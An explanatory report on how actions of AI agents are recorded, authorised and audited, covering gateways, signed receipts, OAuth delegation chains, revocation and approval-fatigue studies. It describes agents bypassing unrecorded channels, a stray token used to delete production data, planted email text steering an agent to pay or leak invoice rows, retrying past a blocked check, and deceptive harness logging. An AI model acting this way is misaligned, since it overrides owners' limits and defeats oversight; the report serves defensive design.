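A gateway is a component through which every action of a certain kind must pass, such as a company's outgoing mail server. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording the behaviour of groups of agents, places recorders at five such points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if entries 56 and 58 are present and 57 is not, an investigator knows that an entry is missing. The investigator cannot use the numbering to detect actions that take a route without a recorder.

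Whether a gateway is independent depends on who is in dispute. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* counts a gateway as independent if a different team in the same company runs it. That standard is reasonable when a company is checking the team responsible for its agent, but a customer suing the company would have less reason to accept it.

The service on which the agent acts is often a better source. Railway could keep its own record of the PocketOS deletion whatever Cursor's log contained, and a bank has its own list of payments. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a way for the agent's owner to obtain and verify such records:

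1. The agent calls the service and presents a signed authorisation token, which contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, its result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public transparency log.
4. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to that token, then checks and decrypts them.

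The agent and its operator don't have the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. They also can't redirect one to another reader, because replacing the encryption key would invalidate the token's signature.

The public log can also return incomplete results. If it held 20 receipts for an agent and returned only 10, those 10 would still pass every check. Figuera suggests that owners could download the whole log, search several independent logs, or obtain a signed statement that the results are complete. The first version of the system does not guarantee completeness.

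A model provider's copies show the actions the model requested, but not whether the harness carried them out. The copies may also be incomplete. Dai and colleagues could retrieve copies of only 426 of 584 calls from the later runs of cline and opencode, which stream their requests. A provider also has its own interests, so Anthropic would not be a neutral witness in a dispute over whether its model caused the PocketOS deletion.

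If only the service signs a receipt, the service could invent a call that the agent never made. Records from both sides make this harder. According to Figuera, the open-source project Signet has introduced co-signing, in which the server signs receipts for its responses with its own key. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for investigating accidents involving groups of robots and software agents. Senders sign every message, and the record also includes delivery receipts. If there is a receipt for a message that isn't in the record, an investigator can tell that the record is incomplete.

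### PeerReview: networks whose members audit each other

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents a method of mutual record-keeping for networks of computers that belong to different organisations. Each computer keeps its own hash-chained log. When one sends a message, it logs the message and attaches a signed copy of its latest hash. The recipient also logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own. Each then has proof that the other logged the exchange. If either later produces a log that omits the exchange, its signed hash won't match that log.

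Every node also has a set of witnesses, which are other nodes that audit it. They collect its signed hashes and regularly request its log. They then feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of the node's software and compare the outputs with those in the log. Any difference is evidence of a fault, and other nodes can check that evidence themselves.

A node exposes another when it has proof of misbehaviour, and suspects another when a message or a request for the log goes unanswered. PeerReview makes two guarantees about nodes that follow the rules, which the paper calls correct:

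- **Completeness.** If a node never acknowledges a message from a correct node, every correct node eventually suspects it permanently. If a node breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node eventually exposes or permanently suspects either that node or an accomplice.
- **Accuracy.** No correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it permanently.

Completeness here refers to the detection of faults, though it depends on logs that contain every message exchanged with a correct node.

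Both guarantees depend on the assumptions that messages between correct nodes eventually arrive, that nobody can forge signatures or defeat the hash function, and that each node has a key tied to a unique identity. Witnesses also need a reference copy of the software, which must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Each group of a node and its witnesses must also include at least one correct member. Otherwise, the network may miss faults, but it still won't accuse a correct node.

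AI agents are difficult to treat as deterministic, since a model may respond differently to the same prompt. Du and Chen, who also rely on replay, require fixed model weights, fixed random seeds and a server that handles one request at a time. Processing several requests together changes the order in which the server rounds its calculations, which can change the result. For a commercial model on somebody else's servers, they can offer only statistical evidence from repeated runs.

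One way round this would be to log the model's replies as inputs and replay only the harness, much as PeerReview logs the time of each event so that witnesses can reproduce it. That could expose a harness that altered the model's commands, but it would not verify the replies. Exchanging signed hashes doesn't require determinism. Haeberlen and colleagues note that a different way of checking the record could replace replay, so an auditor could compare an agent's logged messages with its permissions.

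PeerReview also can't verify what a node reports about the outside world. The paper's example is a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Detecting the false report would require another station nearby or a satellite image.

### Collusion, bypasses and cost

Two dishonest nodes can hide what passes between them. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a node that sees another break the rules and conceals the violation. They argue that such faults have little practical importance, because the guilty nodes behave correctly as far as everyone else can see. Their argument is less reassuring in a shared environment, where agents from two companies could conceal an exchange that harms someone outside the network.

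Figuera's scheme similarly assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest. If they all collude with the operator, they can fabricate any records they like. Transactions that involve several services offer some protection. If a merchant has a receipt for a payment and the bank has none, an investigator has good reason to be suspicious.

An agent may also act through a channel that nobody records. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder misses actions that bypass its gateway. They suggest running the gateway on secure hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make bypassing harder, but a stolen hardware key or an unmonitored channel could still defeat it. An agent that found a token in a stray file, as the PocketOS agent did, might contact a service directly, and the service's own record would then be much more useful than the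 gateway's.

Dai and colleagues blocked such routes by cutting off all network access except through their logging program, and no outside connection succeeded in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. But isolation can also block connections an agent needs. When they repeated the aider test this way, aider could no longer download a file listing the model's output limits, and seven runs ended after one call. They had to supply the limit by hand and start again. An agent that deals with many outside companies would need far more exceptions than a coding agent in a sandbox.

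If an agent calls no participating service, Figuera's log stays empty, and its owner can't tell whether the agent was idle or acting elsewhere. Figuera suggests that selected services could send signed messages at regular intervals, so that a gap would indicate suppression. Nobody has built this, and an operator might be able to block those messages as well. The messages also wouldn't show an agent's dealings with services outside the selected group.

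Investigators must then decide what to infer from missing evidence. Du and Chen calculate a range for each party's responsibility. Missing messages can widen this range but cannot raise its lower end. Destroying evidence therefore creates uncertainty but does not clear the person who destroyed it. The method works only if all influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel.

Keeping an independent record often requires only modest computing resources. The logging program in the Hearsay study added a median of about one millisecond to each model call. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it was used to check, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the ledger kept each version. Storing only what was needed for the comparison would have reduced this to 1.08 times. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt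 and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one, excluding network delays. Each receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte.

PeerReview needs more resources because witnesses repeat each other's work. With two witnesses per server, a file server's capacity fell to about a third of its usual level, although it could postpone audits until quieter periods. With five witnesses per node, average traffic in an email network rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. If the network must detect every fault, message traffic grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits the network to a few hundred nodes. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault allows much larger networks.

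Persuading other parties to keep suitable records may be harder than paying for the computation. In May 2026 Figuera reported that no service had adopted the receipt scheme and that none had a reason to. Regulators could require receipts, or payment systems could settle only transactions that have one.

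## How permission is granted, passed on and recorded

A complete action log covers only what an agent did. To decide whether Northgate Joinery's agent had permission to pay £900, an investigator also needs to know who gave that permission, on what terms, and whether it was still in force. The answers depend largely on how the agent got its access.

### Borrowed access and shared keys

The easiest way to let an agent use an account is to give it the user's password, or a token that a server issued to the user. The service then can't distinguish the agent from the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and is identified to the service as acting for the user, with some of the user's rights. A server can limit the scope and duration of either kind of access, so the main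 difference for an investigator is who appears to have acted.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online login standards, reports that services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own. If Northgate's finance manager gave the agent her password, the bank's list of transfers would attribute the £900 payment to her. The list would still be an independent record of the payment, but it couldn't show whether she or the agent had made it. South also considers it nearly impossible to distinguish a user's actions from those of an agent that operates a web browser by clicking and typing.

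When several agents share a static API key, a long-lived string that a program sends with each request, the key identifies the company whose agents are calling but not the individual agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft by an Anthropic engineer that does not represent the company's position, explains why agents share keys. Customers create agents for each channel, repository or pipeline, but the person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials for the services it will use. In practice, all the agents in an installation end up with the same credential.

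The available figures suggest that static keys are still common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. *IETF AIMS* (IAMDevBox), a post on a developers' blog, mentions an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. In that analysis, 53% of the servers relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth, the main standard for delegated access. Both sources repeat other people's figures, which describe organisations and published code rather than deployed agents. But if the figures are even roughly right, many agents have no individual grant against which an investigator could check their actions.

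### An on-behalf-of exchange

OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service access to their account at another without sharing their password. A calendar service might use it to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. An authorisation server checks who the user is, obtains their consent and issues the calendar service an access token, which the airline accepts.

Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, adapt this process so that the user approves a particular agent as well as an application. For Northgate, it would work as follows:

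1. The agent, invoice-agent-3, gives its identifier to the client, which is the application through which the finance manager uses it.
2. The client sends the manager's browser to the authorisation server, along with the agent's identifier and the scope it wants.
3. The manager logs in and consents. The server may display a screen listing the client, the agent and the scope.
4. The server sends the client a short-lived code that works only once and only for this combination of manager, client and agent.
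5. The client returns the code together with an actor token, a credential that proves the agent's identity.
6. The server checks that the actor token belongs to the agent the manager approved. If it belongs to another agent, the server returns an error. Otherwise it issues an access token.
7. The client presents the access token to the bank, which checks it before making a payment.

If the token doesn't cover a request, the bank refuses it and replies with the required scope, so the client can ask the manager for further consent.

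The contents of the access token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "northgate-login",
  "aud": "northgate-bank",
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "azp": "accounts-app",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-3" },
  "scope": "pay:supplier-invoices",
  "iat": 1794474000,
  "exp": 1794477600
}
```

The outer "sub" (subject) identifies the person the agent acts for, and the "sub" inside "act" (actor) identifies the agent. Other fields identify the issuing server, the service that should accept the token, and the client. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:00 and 10:00 UTC on 12 November 2026.

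An agent or service that already has a user's token can use the simpler exchange that Jones and colleagues define. It sends the authorisation server the user's token as a "subject token" and its own as an "actor token", and receives a new token that identifies both parties. If it sends only the subject token, the server can issue an impersonation token but not a delegated one. Senarath and Dissanayaka designed their version partly because the standard provides no way to ask the user to approve an agent.

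The sample token's scope covers supplier invoices but contains no amount, because an OAuth scope is a list of short labels whose meaning each service defines. Northgate's grant G-118 had a limit of £500 per invoice. If that limit existed only in Northgate's own files, the bank had no reason to refuse the £900 payment at 09:14. An investigator who checked the payment only against the token would find it permitted, even though it violated G-118.

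The "act" field also identifies the agent that received the token, which may not be the program that used it. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which, like the Railway token, work for anyone who has them. If another agent used invoice-agent-3's token, the bank's log would still attribute the payments to invoice-agent-3. A server can prevent this by linking the token to a private key and requiring the caller to prove that it has the key. FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security profile for high-risk services such as banking, requires this kind of token, according to South's white paper.

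Even an accurate identifier may not lead to a responsible person. MCP originally relied on a registration method that lets any client sign itself up with a server, and South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or organisation. Agents that work for a whole team cause another difficulty, because the sample token has a single subject and no widely used protocol supports an agent that serves several people with different permissions in the same conversation.

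### Permission signed by the user

In the on-behalf-of exchange, the authorisation server signs the token. The signature is evidence that the server recorded the manager's consent, but the manager signs nothing herself. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a design in which she would. It uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token contains information about the user. An OpenID provider, such as Google, issues it in the same way as for an ordinary login.
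- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can also describe its capabilities, its limitations and its relationships to other systems.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. The user signs it, and it contains a reference to each of the other two tokens, such as a hash. It also specifies the scope, and an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn permission.

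A service verifies all three before granting access. If somebody substitutes another agent's ID token, its hash won't match the one the user signed. The delegation token can also include an address for logging, which would help an investigator connect the permission with the actions taken under it.

South and colleagues illustrate the value of the agent-ID token with the example of an agent that logs in to a medical portal using a physician's credentials. The portal gives it access to everything a physician could see, including a video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the agent had presented a token describing its limits, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

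A user's signature could be stronger evidence of permission than a server's if the user controls the signing key. If the company supplying the agent keeps the key and signs automatically, the signature adds little evidence. The design also reduces privacy, because the OpenID provider could track which services a person's agents use.

### Passing permission on

An agent may give part of its task to another agent, which then needs permission of its own. The sequence of grants from the person to the agent that finally acts is a delegation chain. Otsuka and colleagues state the rule that each step must narrow the permitted actions and never widen them. If *S*₀ is the set of actions the user may take and *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on are the scopes granted at each step, then

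*S*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀

so no agent in the chain can have a power that the user lacked. Strictly, a scope may also stay the same from one step to the next.

Suppose Northgate and its bank fix the earlier problem by including spending limits in their tokens. As before, the finance manager has given invoice-agent-3 permission G-118, and the agent now passes part of it to a sub-agent that deals with only one supplier.

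| Grant | From | To | Payees | Limit per invoice | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job authority | Northgate | finance manager | any supplier | £5,000 | when she leaves the post |
| G-118 | finance manager | invoice-agent-3 | any supplier | £500 | 31 December 2026 |
| G-131 | invoice-agent-3 | timber-agent | Aldous Timber | £200 | 30 November 2026 |

The sub-agent, timber-agent, then sends the bank four requests.

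| Date | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | £180 to Aldous Timber | accepted |
| 20 November | £350 to Aldous Timber | refused: above the £200 limit |
| 20 November | £180 to another supplier | refused: wrong payee |
| 2 December | £180 to Aldous Timber | refused: G-131 has expired |

The manager could have made all four payments, and invoice-agent-3 could have made them under G-118, but timber-agent has only the permissions G-131 covers. If timber-agent tried to give a fourth party a limit of £300, the authorisation server should refuse to issue the token.

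Agents can together exceed a spending limit even when each one's grant is narrower than the original. Suppose G-118 also had a limit of £1,000 a month, and invoice-agent-3 gave two sub-agents £600 a month each. Both grants are narrower than G-118, but together they allow £1,200. To enforce the limit, the bank or the authorisation server would have to keep a running total of spending by all the agents whose permission came from G-118.

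Agents can narrow a grant in two ways, which leave different records. With token exchange, invoice-agent-3 requests a more limited token for the sub-agent from the authorisation server. This takes time, but the server has a record of each step. Some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent add restrictions to its own token and pass it on without contacting the server. That suits agents that work across many organisations, but the original issuer may have no record of the second grant. An investigator would then have to obtain the token itself.

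The OAuth standard can represent a chain by placing one "act" field inside another. In timber-agent's token, the outer field would identify timber-agent and the inner one invoice-agent-3. Jones and colleagues specify that a service must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The earlier actors are included for information only, and their fields contain identities but no limits. The standard allows the new token to be narrower than the old one but does not require it. If the authorisation server mistakenly gave timber-agent a limit of £2,000, the bank would accept a £1,500 payment, and the token would not show that G-118 allowed only £500. Finding the error would require the server's record of every grant in the chain.

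The recorded chain may also end before the action is complete. An agent's token often gives it access to an MCP server, which then uses its own credentials to contact another service, such as a customer database. The database's log might therefore identify only the MCP server. According to South's white paper, MCP has not fully standardised how servers connect to these other services, and developers often build their own solutions. Forwarding the agent's token to the database would preserve the agent's identity but expose the token to theft. It is safer to exchange the token for a new one that identifies both the agent and the MCP server.

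Agents that belong to different organisations may describe permissions in different terms. South and colleagues give the example of a project management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data on a user's behalf. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation of the permission, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. Either the user or the project management agent approves this interpretation, which is then logged. The user's approval would be better evidence of what the user permitted, because the project management agent might also have misunderstood the user.

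### Expiry and revocation

Access tokens usually expire quickly. The samples in the OAuth standard last between a minute and an hour. A short life limits what a thief can do with a stolen token and how long an agent can continue after someone withdraws its permission. Carleton's design relies on expiry alone. When a company retires an agent, the platform that hosts it stops signing the statements that the agent exchanges for access tokens. The sample statement lasts five minutes, so if an access token lasts an hour, a retired agent could keep working for up to 65 minutes.

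Revocation is meant to work faster, but it doesn't automatically pass down a chain. In the OAuth standard, token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the finance manager revoked G-118, timber-agent's token could remain valid until it expired, unless Northgate's system had its own way of passing on the revocation. The problem is worse for tokens that agents have narrowed without contacting a server, because the issuer may not know who has them. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved".

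The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework would help by letting servers notify one another of events such as a revoked login. Another option is to limit how many times an agent can use a token. If timber-agent could make only ten payments of up to £200 each, it could spend no more than £2,000, however late the bank learned that the agent's permission had ended.

These delays matter when deciding who is responsible. If timber-agent paid an invoice ten minutes after the manager revoked G-118, the payment was unauthorised from her point of view, but the bank may have had no way of knowing. To resolve the dispute, an investigator would need to know when the manager revoked G-118, when the bank received the notice and when the agent made the payment. The records must also outlast the agent. Carleton requires that a platform never give a retired agent's identifier to a new one, so that an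 old log entry can't appear to refer to the wrong agent.

### Work on standards

Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them. Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft expired in February 2026. The IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads, WIMSE, adopted a broader draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group is now developing the text, which isn't yet a standard, and no company has to follow it.

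The July 2026 text, the last before the change, requires every agent to have a unique identifier and a credential that expires, preferably soon. It calls static API keys an "antipattern", a common practice that developers should avoid. The model itself must never have access to credentials, because an outsider might manipulate it into revealing them. If an agent framework asks the user to confirm an action, the authorisation server must still issue a grant that others can verify, because the user's click alone doesn't count as authorisation. Operators must also keep tamper-evident logs of authorisation decisions.

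In an earlier version, from March, Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum contents of those logs: the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, any risk assessment, and any revocation with its cause. An investigator with all of this could connect an action to the permission behind it, although the list doesn't explicitly include the limits of that permission.

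The draft assembles existing standards and defines no new protocols. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from people involved in the work, argues that the real shortage is guidance on how to combine standards already used on a very large scale. Guidance may not be enough, though, because existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the acting agent across different types of token (McGuinness, 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*). An investigator might therefore find the same agent recorded differently at each step. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining evidence of the user's consent with delegation through several agents. The last two documents are early drafts by individuals.

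The OpenID Foundation concluded in an October 2025 white paper that current standards work well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation while the user is present. They work less well when agents cross organisational boundaries, keep running after the user has left or create sub-agents. Besides Shared Signals, the foundation is developing a common interface that lets a service check with a separate system whether to allow a request. Such a system could record every decision in one place.

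The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published a concept paper on agent identity with five areas of focus. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the paper in April 2026, it contained no guidance on implementation, so a company could not have used it as a checklist for its own authorisation records.

### Broad scopes and vague instructions

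A chain can be valid at every step and still give an agent far more power than its task requires. One reason is that an OAuth token with several scopes and several target services grants every scope at every service. Suppose a developer wants an agent to read a production database and delete files in a test environment. A single token with the scopes "read" and "delete" for both systems would also let the agent delete production data, which nobody meant to allow, as in the PocketOS case.

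People also grant broad permissions to avoid constant interruptions. South's white paper describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget towards the most effective campaigns, which could involve hundreds of requests within seconds. Nobody could review each one properly, and users who receive too many prompts start approving them by reflex. The practical alternative is to approve a set of limits in advance, but the analyst then has to predict what the agent will need.

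Most people would rather state those limits in ordinary language. South and colleagues consider this too unreliable to be the only safeguard, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They distinguish between limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, and limits on resources, such as files and databases. A computer can enforce a rule that a directory is read-only, but defining every action that counts as drafting a report is much harder. They therefore recommend using resource limits as the foundation and treating task instructions as guidance.

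South and colleagues have a model translate the user's words into formal rules, which the user then checks. In their example, a user gives an agent access to a project's directories but not to the financial folders, and the model produces a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023". The user might not notice that the rule omits another financial folder, or that it won't cover one created next year. They acknowledge both kinds of problem and leave testing such translations to future work. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats the translation of a plain-language task into permissions as out of scope.

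If the agent opened a financial folder that the formal rule had missed, an investigator would find that the rule allowed the access but the user's instruction prohibited it. The authorisation record should include the original instruction as well as the translated rule and the user's approval of that rule, because without the instruction the access would appear to be authorised.

### The confused deputy

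A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority for the outsider's purposes. AI agents are vulnerable to this because they read emails, web pages and documents as they work, and may treat text that an outsider has planted there as instructions.

Suppose planted text in an email leads invoice-agent-3 to pay £450 to a real supplier for goods that Northgate never ordered. The manager granted the permission, the token is genuine, the payee is on the list and the amount is below £500, so every check succeeds and comparing the log with G-118 reveals no violation. Keeping credentials away from the model wouldn't have helped, because the harness uses them to carry out whatever payment the model requests. A narrower grant might have prevented the payment. If G-118 had covered only invoices that matched a purchase order, the bank or a payment gateway could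 have refused the request, and the attempt would have been a recorded violation.

Kasselman and colleagues mention the confused deputy only as one of the patterns that monitoring systems should look for. An action log could help identify the cause if it included the documents the agent had read, or at least their hashes, as Bindschaedler and colleagues' system does. An investigator could then find the email and perhaps trace its sender. The authorisation record alone would point to the finance manager, who did nothing wrong in giving a reasonable permission.

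South and colleagues warn that planted text could also cause a model to write or accept permission rules broader than the user wanted. They suggest setting permissions separately from the agent's ordinary conversations, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. If the user approved the rules without noticing that they were too broad, later agents could have powers the user never meant to give, even if they narrowed the scope correctly at every step.

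## Checking recorded actions against recorded permission

Comparing Northgate's £900 payment with the £500 limit in grant G-118 was easy because both records included an amount. Many comparisons fail because one of the records lacks a detail the rule depends on.

### Complied, violated or undecidable

Nian and colleagues focus on structural policies, which are rules that a program can check against a log, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". A check has three possible outcomes: the action complied with the rule, the action violated it, or the record is insufficient to decide. They call the third outcome undecidable (⊥).

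They prove that a single missing field can leave a rule undecided. If a field that a rule *π* requires is missing from every step in the log *L* that could help to decide *π*, then *π*(*L*) = ⊥. A harness usually writes every entry of a given kind in the same format, so one omission can affect every rule that needs the field.

Suppose Northgate's log contained the payee and time of each payment but not the amount. Nobody could use it to check the £500 limit, a monthly cap or a rule that a director must approve payments above £2,000, however many payments the log contained. Rules about payees would still be checkable, and the bank's list of transfers could supply the missing amounts.

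The result depends on a strict reading of "requires". If one rule combined the £500 limit with a list of approved suppliers, a payment to an unlisted supplier would violate the rule whatever the amount.

Logs that follow official guidance can still have gaps of this kind. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the minimum log fields in the IETF working group's draft include the requested action but not details such as its recipient. A company could log every required field and still be unable to show that its agent had emailed only permitted addresses.

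Missing steps can be as damaging as missing fields. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting round the check.

### The email case

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* extends these verdicts from single actions to claims about many actions. A claim that every action met a policy is contradicted if the records establish a violation, supported if they establish that the evidence covers every action and that each one complied, and undecidable otherwise. A claim such as "Our agent is safe" leaves out everything that must be specified before anyone reads the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule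 for reaching a verdict.

The paper illustrates the method with a fictional firm whose agent summarises documents from one folder and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version of this statement is that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires each such email to have a grant from the firm's authorisation server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. The relevant records are the agent's log, the server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway through which all external email must pass.

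In **State A**, the auditor has only the agent's settings, which include an approval step and place no limit on whom the agent may email. The agent could therefore write to anyone, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The settings contain no evidence about the emails it sent, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim is true.

In State B, the server's log shows that a user called Alvarez approved a grant for email tx-19 at 10:02:11. The agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged its delivery a second after that. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three records, and the gateway computed the hash itself. This proves that tx-19 complied, but the claim about March still depends on every other email.

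**State C: a confirmation without a grant.** The gateway delivered email tx-23 to a press address. The agent's log shows that Alvarez confirmed the email in the chat interface, but lists no grant. The server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. This proves a violation of P-7, which contradicts the claim about March.

**State D is a lost log.** The agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. The auditor separately reports the lost log as a record-keeping failure.

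**In State E, a signed log lacks one email.** The agent's log passes every signature and hash chain check. It contains three emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no matching grant, but the verdict is undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

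### Why one exception is enough

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim. Any account of what happened in March that fits the evidence includes that violation, no matter how many other emails complied or how many other records the firm lost.

Supporting the claim is much harder. If the gateway delivered 400 emails with attachments, an auditor would have to match all 400 to grants and also rule out any route around the gateway. If the auditor could match only 399, the claim would be undecidable. The agent's log can't resolve this, because an operator could have left a violation out of it.

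In state C, the violation is the absence of a grant, so an auditor needs a complete record to show that the claim is contradicted. State D looks much the same from the agent's side, but the claim is undecidable because the server's log is missing. A firm could therefore turn a contradicted claim into an undecidable one by losing all its grant logs. A contract could remove this advantage by treating a missing record as a breach in itself. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records cannot settle a claim.

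### Confirmations and grants

The entry for tx-23 doesn't count as approval, even though it contains a recipient, an attachment hash and the time at which Alvarez confirmed the email, because the agent's own software wrote it. If that software were faulty or designed to deceive, it could log a confirmation when nobody had clicked anything, or display one attachment and send another. A grant comes from a server outside the agent's control, which ties the approval to a particular recipient and file before the agent acts.

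Alvarez may still have read the email and wanted to send it. If so, the firm's original statement that a person approves every external email would be true of tx-23, even though the email violated P-7. The verdict concerns only the policy as written, so a manager deciding whether to discipline Alvarez would need to know more.

### Rules about meaning

A program can check an email's recipient, a payment's amount or whether permission was granted beforehand by comparing recorded values. It can't check compliance with "disclose nothing confidential" this way, because compliance depends on what a document reveals and what its reader already knows. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* treats such rules as outside what its method can check, even when every record is available.

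A rule that depends on meaning can sometimes be replaced by one that can be checked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an external auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send the file. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so no check of that single action would reveal the problem.

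The monitor records which files the agent used to make each new file, so it can connect report.csv with the raw rows. If part of that history is missing, it returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe or forbidden. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers also let it block actions, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

A file's history is only a rough guide to what the file discloses. A genuine summary comes from the raw rows, just as a copy does, so the monitor also needs a record of what the agent did with those rows. Even a genuine summary can disclose a raw figure, because the total for a supplier that sent only one invoice is the amount of that invoice.

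An AI model can also judge whether the user's words cover an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that does this for the company's coding agent. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's history. An auditor could use such a model, but should report its judgements separately from findings that anyone can recheck, such as an amount above a limit.

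### What an approval proves

A grant that names the exact recipient and file proves that somebody signed in to the approver's account and approved those details, but not that the approver read or understood them.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in an earlier company post. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a careful user might also approve nearly all of them. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous one. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people pay less attention as requests accumulate, an effect known as approval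 fatigue.

These testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing most prompts with its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But other researchers have also found that people often approve things they shouldn't. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

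| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same information with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

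More information helped, but people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best display. Stating the combined effect had an estimated advantage of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these. Some of those approvals may have been sensible. For example, one of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, and a user who approves that call arguably authorises it by doing so.

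The three studies used different tasks and participants, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, dangerous requests were rarest in Anthropic's study, where participants approved by far the largest share of them. Dangerous requests are probably rare in everyday use too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures.

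Real incidents suggest that the prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the review process contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead without prompts, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A log of that approval would be accurate but would give almost no indication of what the user had knowingly accepted.

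Repeated approval is also weak evidence of a standing permission. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. If a harness stopped requesting approval after the tenth time, it would in effect create a permission that nobody had decided to grant.

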